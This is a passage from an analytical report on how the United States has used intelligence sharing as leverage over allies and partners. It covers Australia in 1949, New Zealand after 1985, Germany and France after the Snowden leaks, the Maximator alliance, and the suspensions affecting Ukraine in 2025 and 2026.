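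The Americans refused to restore the flow of information. Replying to the news on 4 May, the Australian defence minister called the outcome "disappointing" but "not unexpected" (Dedman 1949, *Dedman to Shedden*). The Australians kept tightening their rules. According to *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt 1949), by July Evatt's department had checked everyone whose work might involve secret defence papers and was starting on the rest of its staff. It had also issued new instructions on classified documents, and since the previous October it had posted guards, recorded visitors and put an iron grille across a ground-floor passage. Shedden was still sending progress reports to Washington in September.

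### Whether reform bought readmission

The order of events mostly supports the obvious lesson that security reform was a condition of access. Chifley resisted when MI5 asked politely, agreed in principle once he had seen convincing evidence, and went ahead only after the Americans had rejected his final appeal. The evidence about Bernie probably did more than the embargo to change his mind, but the embargo stopped him from delaying any longer.

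Creating ASIO did not immediately restore Australia's access. The Americans kept the ban, which was reasonable if they were waiting for the new agency to work. ASIO had 94 officers by July 1949 and 141 a year later. But the Americans also had political doubts, which more officers could not settle. In 1949 the US Navy wanted to exclude Australia from intelligence altogether, and the Sydney Review of Books quotes it complaining of "political immaturity" and "a leftish government". Honest History's review of Horner's official history likewise describes American suspicion of Australian security and hostility to Chifley's politics. On 11 April 1949, while Shedden was in Washington, the CIA circulated a secret estimate titled *Communist Influence in Australia*.

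In December 1949 Australian voters replaced Chifley with Robert Menzies, a strong anti-communist. Relations with Washington improved, and in February 1951 Australia, the United States and New Zealand drafted the ANZUS security treaty. Australia regained access to American intelligence in stages, and by 1956 the revised UKUSA appendices provided for nearly complete exchange between the NSA and the signals centre in Melbourne. Because ASIO was growing while a government the Americans preferred was settling in, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Reform looks necessary, but it was clearly not sufficient in the spring of 1949, and Australia had no way of finding out in advance what would be enough to restore access.

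The effects on Australia also went beyond guards and iron grilles. Reed's charter told ASIO to defend the country against subversion as well as espionage, and much of its early work concerned the Communist Party, which was legal for all but a few months. In 1951 ASIO estimated that about 3,100 people might have to be considered for internment in a war. That August, during a referendum campaign on giving the government powers against communists, its second head, Charles Spry, offered Menzies information from surveillance of a party congress to use in speeches. Horner, who is generally sympathetic to ASIO, points out that its charter did not authorise help with a purely political campaign. The Americans had not asked for any of this, but an ally that builds a security service to satisfy a partner also has to deal with whatever else the service does.

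By the 1980s Australia's position was far stronger. It hosted American communications and intelligence sites at Pine Gap, Nurrungar and North West Cape. In return it received special access to American intelligence, according to *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. New Zealand had no facilities as valuable to Washington when its own dispute began.

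### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

David Lange's Labour Party won the New Zealand election of 1984 on a promise to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. The policy still allowed visits by American warships with conventional engines and weapons. But the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not apply its rule without guessing.

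The Americans asked to send the destroyer USS Buchanan to New Zealand in March 1985, in connection with an ANZUS naval exercise. The ship had conventional engines and may well have carried no nuclear weapons, but Lange refused the visit. The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Cuts-Off Military Ties With New Zealand* quotes his later recollection that "near-uncertainty" was no longer enough and that people would have seen the ship's arrival as a surrender.

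On 4 February 1985 a State Department spokesman said that the American government was deeply disturbed and was considering what to do. In late February it greatly reduced defence and intelligence cooperation with New Zealand, according to an article from the reference publisher EBSCO. It also cancelled ANZUS exercises. An American defence official said that the United States did not need New Zealand's navy of four frigates but wanted to remind its allies that a treaty was a treaty. So the punishment was partly meant to deter other countries from adopting a similar rule.

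In December 1985 Lange introduced a bill to put the ban into law. In August 1986 the United States formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures", in a joint statement with Australia. The newspaper report *U.S. suspends treaty tie* printed the statement. ADST, the American diplomatic history association, dates the suspension to 17 September 1986, but the report had appeared by then. ADST quotes a description of New Zealand's new status as "a friend, but not an ally". New Zealand's parliament passed the law in 1987.

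### What stopped and what kept arriving

Some intelligence still reached New Zealand during the dispute, though accounts often say that the United States cut it off. The best evidence is a footnote in *Intelligence and Security in a Free Society* (Cullen and Reddy, 2016), the first legally required independent review of New Zealand's intelligence agencies. Sir Michael Cullen, a former deputy prime minister, and Dame Patsy Reddy, a lawyer, explain that New Zealand never had to pay for a self-reliant intelligence capability because the Five Eyes signals agencies went on cooperating, despite the suspension of some defence cooperation in the 1980s.

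The cuts therefore fell mainly on the military relationship. New Zealand lost exercises with American forces, the American security guarantee and much of the military-to-military intelligence, but it kept its place in the signals partnership. Britain, Canada and Australia could still send what they had collected themselves, though originator control still applied to American reports. It is much less clear how far the NSA reduced its own supply. Cullen and Reddy report that the agencies continued to cooperate, but do not break this down by country.

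Other channels may also have opened. In December 1985, *A.S.I.O. to help N.Z?* (1985), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported a claim by a Mr Wells that Australia's security organisation, which had good American contacts, would help Lange judge which ships carried nuclear weapons. Nothing confirms his account. If true, the service Australia had founded to regain American trust was helping another country enforce a ban on American ships.

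Washington had reasons to leave the signals exchange mostly alone. Ending it would have deprived the partners of the intelligence New Zealand's stations could collect, and would have made it harder to reach the quick reconciliation American officials still hoped for. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* describes how the US government withdrew the privileges of a close ally but did not want to punish New Zealand too harshly. It also describes how US intelligence agencies expected the quarrel to end if the anti-nuclear policy changed.

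The policy did not change, and the military relationship took decades to recover. In August 2005 the United States let New Zealand join a multinational exercise off Singapore to practise intercepting ships carrying weapons of mass destruction. American officials would not say whether this meant a wider thaw, according to an AFP report in DefenceTalk, *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand* (2005). The two governments signed a declaration on strategic partnership in Wellington in 2010 and another on defence cooperation in Washington in 2012. In November 2016 an American destroyer, USS Sampson, visited New Zealand after the prime minister had accepted that it complied with the 1987 law. It was the first such visit in more than thirty years, and the law was still in force.

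### What New Zealand had at stake

Cullen and Reddy also obtained figures from the agencies on how much New Zealand receives. For every report its security service, the NZSIS, supplied to a foreign partner, it received 170. For every report its signals agency, the GCSB, made available, it had access to 99. About half of the security leads the NZSIS investigated came from abroad. The review gives the example of a partner warning that somebody training with a terrorist group in Syria has a New Zealand phone number. New Zealand would have discovered few such leads on its own.

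A small member of any pool receives more than it contributes, so the ratios need some care. Even if all five signals agencies produced the same number of reports and shared every one, each would receive four for every one it supplied. New Zealand's ratio of 99 to one is about 25 times that, assuming that nearly all of its signals reports come from the other four. The NZSIS figure covers foreign partners in general, so it is weaker evidence about the Five Eyes.

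A count of reports also leaves out their value. A hundred reports on the Middle East may help New Zealand less than one on illegal fishing in its own waters, a threat that worries its government. The count also omits contributions that never become a New Zealand report, such as raw intercepts. The GCSB ran a radio station at Tangimoana and a satellite station at Waihopai, from which it could see about a quarter of commercial geosynchronous satellites. Keith Locke, a former Green member of parliament and critic of the agencies, argues in *Cullen and Reddy don’t make a convincing case for the spy agencies* that leaked documents showed the GCSB spying on many Asian and Pacific governments for the Five Eyes. That would be a real contribution, though it would also harm New Zealand's diplomatic relations.

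Even with these corrections, the dependence is very large. In 2014/15 the two agencies together had about 570 staff and spent about NZ$132 million. Replacing what they received from partners would not take a hundred times those resources, because many of the partners' reports would be of no use to Wellington, but Cullen and Reddy still considered full self-reliance extremely expensive. They called the Five Eyes by far New Zealand's most valuable intelligence arrangement. Their figures come from long after the dispute, so they show what New Zealand could lose today rather than what it lost in 1985.

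### Whether exclusion disciplines members

The New Zealand case can be read as evidence that exclusion hurts enough to keep members in line. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, written during George H. W. Bush's presidency, argued that New Zealand's forces had become weaker because they could not replace the lost intelligence and training. It also stressed that every other American ally still admitted American ships. The Foundation wanted to keep the sanctions, so it had a motive to describe them as effective. But losing the chance to train with much larger forces must have had some effect on such a small military, and other governments could see that banning the ships had consequences.

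New Zealand did not give in, which counts against this reading. It wrote the ban into law two years after the cuts began, accepted two decades of military exclusion, and eventually got most of the relationship back without repealing the ban. Other allies did not copy the ban, but that is weak evidence of deterrence, since many of them had no wish to. Australia, for example, had the same treaty and more to lose, but its government also thought access for American ships was essential to the alliance.

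The other reading, that New Zealand kept its policy and Five Eyes survived, fits the events better. But New Zealand kept most of its signals cooperation because Washington chose not to end it, so the case doesn't show that a member can defy the United States without serious consequences. Nobody knows whether Lange's policy would have survived a complete cut-off, which would have forced voters to choose between paying for their own intelligence system and doing without one.

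Soviet access to Australian files directly endangered American secrets, so cutting the flow of information protected those secrets as well as punishing Australia. New Zealand's ban put no secrets at risk, so Washington could punish the country through the military alliance and leave the signals exchange, which also served American interests, mostly in place. This suggests that membership protects an ally better in a political dispute than in one about leaks, but the evidence is only two cases, and the intelligence suspensions of 2025 complicate the pattern.

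An ally that depended on American AI models would be in a weaker position than New Zealand was. New Zealand's three other partners collected their own intelligence and could keep sending it. When US restrictions led Anthropic to suspend its two models in June 2026, no other Five Eyes country had a comparable model.

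## Germany and France after 2013: allies outside the inner circle

Germany and France are far larger than Australia and New Zealand and have worked with the NSA for decades, but only as third parties. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked thousands of the agency's documents, which showed that the United States was spying on both countries while exchanging intelligence with them.

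### What third parties give and get

The best-known group that includes third parties is SIGINT Seniors Europe, often called the Fourteen Eyes. It began in 1982 with nine members and mainly tracked the Soviet military, according to The Intercept (2018). After the September 2001 attacks, it grew to fourteen members and turned to counterterrorism. An NSA text released by the Swedish broadcaster SVT (2013) lists the members as the Five Eyes plus Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

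The heads of the agencies meet once a year, and in June 2010 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, hosted their meeting in Berlin. They agreed in principle to share more on Afghanistan, terrorism, piracy and the defence of computer networks, according to the NSA newsletter item *SIGINT Partnership Agrees to Greater Sharing on Afghanistan, CT, Piracy, and CND* (2010). The third parties therefore contributed and received intelligence on agreed topics, whereas the UKUSA founders share by default.

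Some third parties also rank above others. Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway belonged to a smaller group, the Nine Eyes. The Guardian found in British documents that Germany was "a little grumpy" about not being invited.

Some countries have more to offer because international fibre-optic cables cross their territory. Under RAMPART-A, a programme the NSA started in 1992, a partner country hosts American equipment and gives the agency access to these cables. In return, the partner can use American tools to process and analyse the data flowing in and out of the country. By 2013 the NSA had set up at least 13 such sites, nine of them active, and could reach more than three terabits of data per second. In 2009 its analysts wrote over 9,000 reports from this source alone.

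The partner also promises not to use the technology to collect data on Americans, and the NSA promises not to use the access to collect data on the partner's citizens. Both promises have exceptions, which the NSA did not spell out. Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that the NSA's promise was easy to get around. If the same cable crosses Denmark and Germany, and each country forbids only searches for its own citizens, the NSA can search for Germans in Denmark and for Danes in Germany. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had used Danish cables to spy on German, French, Swedish and Norwegian politicians.

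France made its own arrangement, code-named Lustre, with the Five Eyes. Its foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, began discussing closer cooperation with the NSA and GCHQ in November 2006 and signed a memorandum on data exchange with the NSA in 2011. France supplied metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. French services gave the NSA more than 70 million of these records in about a month around the end of 2012. Far less is publicly known about what the DGSE received in return.

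Germany wanted to move to a higher tier. NSA papers quoted by DW describe the BND as "eager" for closer ties since 1962. The German government had also reinterpreted its communications privacy law to let the BND share protected information more freely, which the papers list as a success. Germany still remained a third party.

### Partners as targets

Cooperation did not protect these countries from American interception. Poitras, Rosenbach and colleagues, in *How the NSA Targets Germany and Europe*, quote an internal presentation in which the NSA says it can, "and often do[es]", target the signals of most third parties. Another document exempts second parties from targeting. The Americans also ranked their intelligence interests in each country, with 1 the most urgent. German foreign policy and economic stability got a 3, and arms exports, new technologies and trade a 4, according to DW's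 *Germany*. These priorities were middling, well below those for China or Russia, but they have little to do with shared enemies.

The public had trouble distinguishing NSA spying on allies from intelligence that allies shared with the NSA. In October 2013 Le Monde reported that the NSA had recorded 70 million French communications in a month. *New Report of N.S.A. Spying Angers France* (Rubin, 2013) described the French government's angry reaction. But the figure matches the number of records that France's own services had handed over under Lustre, so the story had probably mistaken shared data for intercepted data. Poitras and colleagues likewise reported that the NSA was saving data on half a billion German connections a month, and the BND later said it believed that much of this was foreign traffic it had collected and passed on itself.

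### The French offer of 2010

Three years before the Snowden leaks, France nearly secured an American promise not to spy on it. Dennis Blair, the American director of national intelligence, proposed a written pact in which the two countries would renounce spying on each other. France would also have gained access to a highly secure system for retrieving and exchanging intelligence, according to The Telegraph's *Barack Obama Overruled “No-Spying” Pact with France* (2010). The pact would have given France something close to second-party treatment and a firmer promise against spying than the Five Eyes members had.

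The White House stopped the plan. Mazzetti (2010), in *Dispute Over France a Factor in Intelligence Rift*, reported that President Nicolas Sarkozy thought he already had a deal and was angry to lose it. That account comes entirely from unnamed American officials. Sarkozy's chief adviser, Claude Guéant, confirmed on the record only that Blair had discussed such a deal with France's intelligence coordinator and that it was then dropped. An unnamed diplomat told The Telegraph that France had not asked for the pact and did not much mind.

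The NSA had intercepted evidence to the contrary. In March 2010 it reported on a conversation between the French ambassador in Washington and Sarkozy's diplomatic adviser. WikiLeaks published the report five years later, and Euronews' *Read Wikileaks' top French NSA Intercepts* (2015) reprints it. The two men expected Sarkozy to complain to Obama that Washington had backed away from the agreement, and to keep pushing for it. They believed the main sticking point was that the United States wanted to keep spying on France.

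The intercept deserves more weight than the other explanations because the two officials were speaking privately at the time, though even they were reporting their impression of American motives. The Telegraph reported that Obama thought the pact too risky, and French officials blamed turf wars among the American agencies. A commentary from Jagiellonian University says a plan to turn the Five Eyes into "Six Eyes" failed when the CIA vetoed the French demand for a no-spying agreement. HuffPost's *The Countries That Are Exempt From Being Mutually Spied Upon* suggests that the White House doubted whether later French presidents would be as friendly as Sarkozy, and adds that Blair had meant to make Germany the same offer. Most of these explanations could be true together.

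Sovereignty was a long-standing obstacle alongside trust. French governments since de Gaulle had considered the dependence that came with an agreement like UKUSA unacceptable. The Lustre agreement, signed the year after Blair's plan failed, expanded intelligence sharing with France without a no-spy promise or Five Eyes membership.

### Merkel's phone and the German talks

In October 2013 the German government announced that it had evidence that the United States had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel rang Obama to complain and said publicly that spying among friends was unacceptable. The White House replied that it was not monitoring the phone and would not do so in future, but did not say whether it had done so before. German prosecutors opened an investigation but closed it in 2015 because they could not prove the tapping in court.

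The Germans demanded a no-spying agreement and took the Five Eyes as their precedent. At a news conference with President François Hollande in February 2014, a French reporter asked Obama whether France would now get the same agreement as Britain. Obama denied that the precedent existed, saying, "There's no country where we have a no-spy agreement," according to CBS News.

The German talks collapsed in spring 2014. Defense One's *Obama* (2014) recounts that The New York Times reported the collapse a day before Merkel visited the White House in May. Standing beside her, Obama said the aim was to work out the rules for each relationship and avoid misunderstandings. Germany did not get the general promise it had asked for.

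German investigators found two men they suspected of spying for the United States, one in the BND and the other at the defence ministry. On 10 July 2014 the government told the CIA's station chief in Berlin to leave the country, a step allies rarely take in public. But in the same announcement it called close cooperation with its Western partners, especially the United States, essential to German security.

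### Whether members are immune

Obama's denial puzzled people who had long heard that the Five Eyes do not spy on one another. Canada's government had told a member of parliament about a "long-standing convention" against it. But the released UKUSA clauses in the LSIB file contain no such promise, and Deeks (2014) suggests in *No “No Spy” Agreements?* that the members had a gentlemen's understanding rather than a binding commitment. A review group appointed by Obama had also found no formal agreements, only "arrangements or understandings" with a very small number of governments.

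The most detailed evidence is a leaked draft directive from 2005, in which the NSA set out when it could target people in second-party countries. The draft says the UKUSA agreement had "evolved to include a common understanding" that the American and British governments would not target each other's citizens. But each had "reserved the right" to target the other's citizens unilaterally when its national interest required it.

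The procedure was stricter than anything that applied to Germany. The NSA could target a Five Eyes member's people jointly with that member. It could act alone if telling the member would harm American interests, or if the member had refused a request to cooperate. To act alone, staff needed approval from the agency's signals intelligence director, had to justify why the collection was critical, and had to keep the results in NOFORN channels, which are closed to foreign nationals. The other four countries could have read the reassuring paragraph on joint targeting, which the NSA marked as releasable to them, but not the paragraphs on acting alone.

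Since this was a draft, the final rules may have differed. Lux Ex Umbra's *Honour among data thieves, UKUSA version* (2013), a post on a Canadian intelligence blog, argues convincingly that it still reflected existing policy. If the ban had been absolute, a proposal to abandon it would have gone to the NSA's director as a highly restricted paper with long arguments. The draft covers it in a few paragraphs at a fairly low classification. Even so, an unnamed former intelligence official quoted in News Sniffer's *United States Can Spy on Britons Despite Pact, N.S.A. Memo Says* expected such spying to be very rare because the Americans would worry about damaging the relationship.

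Members can also agree to give up some of their citizens' protection. In 2007 the NSA and Britain's liaison office worked out a policy that let American analysts use British email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses they had collected incidentally. The analysts could map chains of contacts from these but could not target the content of Britons' messages without authorisation. The Irish Times' *Secret deal was made to allow NSA store personal data on Britons* reports that the people affected were not suspected of anything.

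Germany had therefore asked for a guarantee that even Britain did not have. The real advantage of being a second party is that the NSA normally does not spy on you and must justify any exception, whereas it needs no exception to spy on a third party. This restraint matters a good deal in practice, but an ally cannot enforce it and may never learn that the NSA has made an exception.

### Maximator, the Europeans' own circle

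*Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed that some of the excluded countries had long had a signals intelligence alliance of their own, also called Maximator. Denmark started it in 1976 with Sweden and Germany, the Netherlands joined in 1978, and France joined in 1985. Jacobs relies on several documents and three independent, unnamed sources in Dutch intelligence. Later in 2020, a German newspaper published a handwritten note by a BND employee that supports the account (*A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances*, 2020).

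The five cooperated mostly to save money, since intercepting satellite traffic required expensive new equipment and they could divide the work. They shared intercepted messages as a group but discussed codebreaking only in pairs. A partner might pass on the algorithm inside a cipher machine, but each country then had to find its own way to break it. Doing their own decryption protected them from a partner who might send them fake messages.

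The alliance was as exclusive as the Five Eyes, which had shut out its members. It turned down other applicants, allegedly including Norway, Spain and Italy, for lack of skill or experience, though politics may have played a part. Belgium, which had little signals intelligence of its own, bought weakened cipher machines, and both alliances could read its messages.

Maximator also depended heavily on the United States, because its most valuable material came from a joint project between the CIA and the BND. From 1970 to 1993, the two services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines they had rigged to more than one hundred countries. The BND gave its Maximator partners the details of the algorithms, which let them read messages from many of those countries.

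The Dutch sometimes helped the Americans and the British. The Dutch electronics company Philips sold a weakened cipher machine that ordinary computers of the time still could not break, so its researchers designed a chip that could do it in about 40 minutes. The NSA had to buy the device from the Dutch. During the Falklands War in 1982, a Dutch specialist travelled to GCHQ to explain how Argentina's Crypto AG machines worked, according to a Dutch source directly involved. A BND author insists that the British got the method from the Americans. Jacobs thinks the British may have asked both and that the Dutch answered first.

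Maximator is a useful but limited precedent for allies left out of an American AI circle. Five medium-sized states with real expertise built an alliance that lasted for decades, and all five also joined the Fourteen Eyes. They could build it because signals intelligence was affordable at their scale and because one of them had a share in an American operation.

### What the anger changed

The leaks forced some concessions. In late 2013 the United States promised not to target the French president's communications. When WikiLeaks published the older intercepts in June 2015, France summoned the American ambassador, who repeated American pledges of close cooperation, Arab News reported. Obama told Hollande that the promise still held and called the intelligence relationship indispensable to the fight against terrorism, according to the White House's *Readout of the President’s Call with French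 President Hollande* (2015). The promise was much narrower than the pact Blair had proposed, since it covered only the president's communications.

Germany's parliament opened an inquiry into the NSA, and the government decided not to renew a contract with the American telephone company Verizon. Merkel proposed European communications networks that would keep emails from passing through the United States. These steps reduced some exposure to American companies but did not replace what the BND got from the NSA.

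Intelligence cooperation was visibly interrupted once. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had been running search terms supplied by the NSA, some of them aimed at European governments and companies. That May the BND stopped passing on internet data from its listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria because the NSA would not give a reason for each search term. German media reported in January 2016 that the exchange had resumed. France moved even closer to the United States after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, when the US government told its military to share operational intelligence with the French more freely.

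## Intelligence withheld in 2025: Ukraine, and allies limiting what they give Washington

In March 2025 the United States stopped giving Ukraine much of the intelligence it relied on to fight Russia. By autumn Britain and the Netherlands were withholding some of their own intelligence from Washington, as Germany had done at Bad Aibling ten years earlier.

### The March 2025 suspension

Ukraine belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor NATO, but since the full-scale invasion of 2022, American intelligence had helped it find Russian targets and anticipate attacks. The CIA also benefited, since according to Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025), it had helped set up at least three secret bases where Ukrainians intercepted Russian communications.

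At the end of February, President Trump and President Zelenskyy argued on camera in the Oval Office. Washington suspended military aid a few days later and intelligence sharing on 5 March. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said on Fox News that Trump "had a real question" about Zelenskyy's commitment to the peace process, according to Times of Israel's *US pauses intelligence sharing with Ukraine*. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, said Zelenskyy would have to show enough willingness to discuss peace on Trump's terms before the pause was lifted, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Superville and Klepper noted in *Trump administration pauses flow of intelligence to Ukraine*, on the day of the announcement, that officials were already hinting the suspension might be short.

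Accounts differ on what stopped. Valeriy Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that everything from the US Defense Department had stopped, mostly satellite imagery. He did not consider this critical because European companies also have satellites, though not all of them focus on troop movements. Two American defence officials told CNN that they had scaled back only the intelligence Ukraine could use to attack Russian forces and were still sharing what it needed to defend itself, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *US officials say offensive aid to Ukraine cut, but defensive one continues*. But The New York Times, as relayed by Meduza, reported that the pause also affected information about incoming Russian strikes. The two kinds of intelligence overlap, since Ukraine can use the position of a missile launcher both to warn of a strike and to attack the launcher.

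The military effects are just as hard to determine. A few days into the halt, the Ukrainian military reported little change at the front, while officers and experts expected cities and infrastructure to suffer more (Kyiv Independent's *'We will adapt' — Ukraine's soldiers say after US intel cut* (2025)). The worst setback was in Kursk, a Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied and that Zelenskyy hoped to trade for Ukrainian land. Russian troops advanced quickly there after the halt and tried to cut the Ukrainians' supply lines, according to a press report reposted on the blog Maya's Corner (2026). The timing suggests a link to the halt, but Russian and North Korean troops had already been pushing the Ukrainians back in Kursk for months. One officer estimated that the cut-off led to hundreds of deaths, according to Euromaidan Press' *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine*.

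The United States lifted the suspension on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia in which Ukraine said it was open to a 30-day ceasefire if Russia agreed. Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* says this shows that intelligence can serve as leverage. The suspension probably did work as leverage, since Ukraine changed its position within six days, but Washington had also stopped sending weapons, and it is unclear which loss worried Kyiv more.

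### Why Britain could not simply fill the gap

Britain and other allies held American intelligence on the war throughout the pause. But under originator control they needed American permission to forward it to Kyiv, and Washington was unlikely to give it while withholding the same reports. The UKUSA clause on third parties was also an obstacle to sharing British intercepts.

*Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?*, from the American think tank CSIS, listed among the important questions in any cut-off whether Europe would be free to pass on American intelligence. It is unclear whether Washington explicitly prohibited Britain from doing so in March 2025, but the existing rules made an explicit prohibition unnecessary.

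Britain could still give Ukraine what it had collected itself, but finished intelligence often mixes sources. A British assessment of a Russian brigade might combine an agent's report with an American satellite picture, and Britain would have to remove the American material, along with anything that hinted at it, before Ukraine could see the rest. Britain had the same difficulty in 1948, when it tried to teach Australians missile research without the American portions. An ally that ignored the rule could have helped Ukraine for a few days, but it would have risked its own access to American intelligence for years.

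The pause pushed Europeans to collect and share more. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France provided two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, according to UNN's *Ukraine can reduce dependence on US intelligence in a few months*. It is unclear what he was counting, and the figure means little if the remaining third includes the missile warnings. At a November 2025 conference where allies discussed how to fill the gap if Washington stopped sharing again, James Appathurai, a NATO official, called American capabilities unique and irreplaceable (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Allies explore how to replace U.S. intelligence if Washington cuts Ukraine off* (2025)).

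They had reason to ask, because that month the Trump administration threatened to suspend aid unless Ukraine accepted a peace framework by Thanksgiving, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cutoff of US Intelligence Could Harm Ukraine More Than Arms Halt* (2025).

### The missing warnings of October 2026

US intelligence sharing with Ukraine had returned to its previous level by August 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US-Ukraine intelligence sharing returns to previous level* (2026). In 2025, Trump had reportedly approved intelligence for Ukrainian strikes on Russian energy sites, and George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said this intelligence had made the strikes significantly more effective.

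Two months later, strikes of this kind prompted a new threat. Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner warned Ukrainian negotiators in Miami that Washington could cut off intelligence if Ukraine kept attacking oil refineries, according to a Ukrainian official quoted by Axios (The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. warned Ukraine on intelligence sharing over refinery strikes at Miami talks* (2026)). On 13 October Zelenskyy confirmed the threat in a television interview and said the United States had not yet acted on it (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing* (2026)).

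In *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different*, Lastovyria (2026) reported that Ukraine received no early warning of ballistic missiles on 13–14 October or on 19 October. People in Kyiv woke to explosions before the sirens sounded. Rescue workers were also in more danger, because Russia often hits the same place twice and rescuers rely on warnings to get clear in time.

Trump said that the United States was still sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Zelenskyy told NBC that sharing had stopped for a time and that the Americans had since "de-blocked" it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied, "There's been no pause" (Ammon News' *Rubio denies US paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026)). American officials blamed the weather and technical problems. On 20 October Zelenskyy announced that the warnings were back (Murdoch's *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (2026)).

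Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian aviation expert, did not find the technical explanation credible because missile detection, missile warnings and Starlink satellite internet are all very reliable, yet had failed at once. That reasoning is weaker if the failures had a common cause. The timing is better evidence of a deliberate cut, though not proof, since the first missiles to arrive without warning came within days of an explicit threat. A report in The Atlantic that the CIA was still sending missile warnings does not settle the matter either, because it appeared on 23 October, after the warnings had resumed, and *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (Livingstone, 2026) describes complaints about the Pentagon, not the CIA.

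An undeclared cut is in some ways worse for the ally than the announced one of 2025. In 2025 Ukraine knew what it had lost and what it had to do to get it back. In October 2026 it could not establish that a decision had been made, so it had nothing definite to negotiate over or show to other allies.

### What Britain and the Netherlands held back

Britain governs several Caribbean territories and has intelligence assets there. It had long helped the United States track boats suspected of carrying drugs, usually by passing information to an American task force in Florida, according to Zavadska's *Britain partially halts intelligence sharing with US over fears of boat strikes*. The US Coast Guard could then stop and search a boat, detain the crew and seize the drugs. In September 2025 American forces began to blow up such boats instead. By early November they had carried out more than 15 strikes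 and killed at least 65 people.

On 11 November CNN reported that Britain had suspended this intelligence. British officials believed the strikes broke international law. Under that law, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can share responsibility for it. The suspension had begun more than a month before it became public, according to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*.

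Neither government confirmed the report. Downing Street did not deny it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*, and a government spokesperson declined to discuss intelligence but called the United States Britain's closest intelligence ally. Washington said the strikes were lawful and denied that any sharing had been suspended, according to The Defense Post's *UK Halts Caribbean Drug-Ship Intel Sharing Following US Strikes*. Both governments had an interest in keeping the quarrel quiet, so Washington's denial is weaker evidence than Britain's refusal to deny the report.

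Canada chose a milder course. It kept working with the US Coast Guard but told the Americans that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). This is another example of originator control, this time by a smaller partner. The drawback is that Canada has to trust the Americans to keep its information out of the targeting, which Britain avoids by withholding intelligence.

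In October 2025 Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, the heads of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they were sharing less with the United States and working more closely with European partners. Reesink said that "sometimes we don't share things anymore". *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (DutchNews, 2025) summarises the interview, in which they said that events inside the United States had directly shaped Dutch intelligence ties for the first time. They had political and moral concerns about what the Americans might do with Dutch material. Akerboom wanted his service to be alert to the politicisation of its intelligence and to human rights violations.

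The limits extended to intelligence on Russia, according to *Letter to Director Gabbard regarding intelligence sharing* (Himes and Castro, 2025), which two Democratic members of Congress sent to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. *Netherlands' Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S. Reflects Larger Trend*, by the intelligence consultancy Grey Dynamics, describes the change as a move from automatic exchange to case-by-case decisions. The Netherlands is a third party, so it had never owed the United States the near-complete exchange that Britain promised.

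Whether the British suspension broke that promise depends on what Britain withheld. Holding back intercepts without American consent would have violated the 1956 text, but holding back sightings from a patrol boat or an aircraft would not. The current rules and the exact material Britain withheld are both secret.

### Disputes inside the Five Eyes

The United States also withheld intelligence from its closest partners in 2025. On 20 July Gabbard signed a directive that classified all information about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations as NOFORN, which barred sharing it with the other four members, according to CBS News. The restriction did not cover operational military intelligence, such as the data that helped Ukraine defend itself (Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025)). Gabbard also restricted sharing among American agencies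 (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US reportedly halts intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025)), so fear of leaks may explain the order better than any quarrel with Britain or Australia. Even so, Five Eyes membership did not get Britain the intelligence, although it was helping to arm Ukraine and had an obvious interest in the talks.

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, was lobbying to remove Canada from the Five Eyes, while Trump was threatening Canadian goods with tariffs. The Washington Examiner's *Navarro backs Canada's membership to Five Eyes alliance after conflicting report* quoted Navarro calling the story "crazy stuff" and reported him saying the administration would never jeopardise national security with allies like Canada. GZERO Media's *Will the Five Eyes become Four Eyes?* noted that the Financial Times stood by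 its reporting.

Canada stayed in the Five Eyes. Expelling it would have been awkward, because Britain could have kept sending its own intelligence to Ottawa, and the United States would have lost what Canada collects in the Arctic.

US relations with Canada were still poor in late 2026. In November, IBTimes UK's *'Slap in the Face'* (2026) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had limited defence engagement with Canada in a classified memo. Like American sanctions on New Zealand after 1985, the memo concerned military ties rather than intelligence. Other cooperation continued, and in August the five governments had issued a joint security communiqué with a section on AI.

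### How much leverage the smaller partners have

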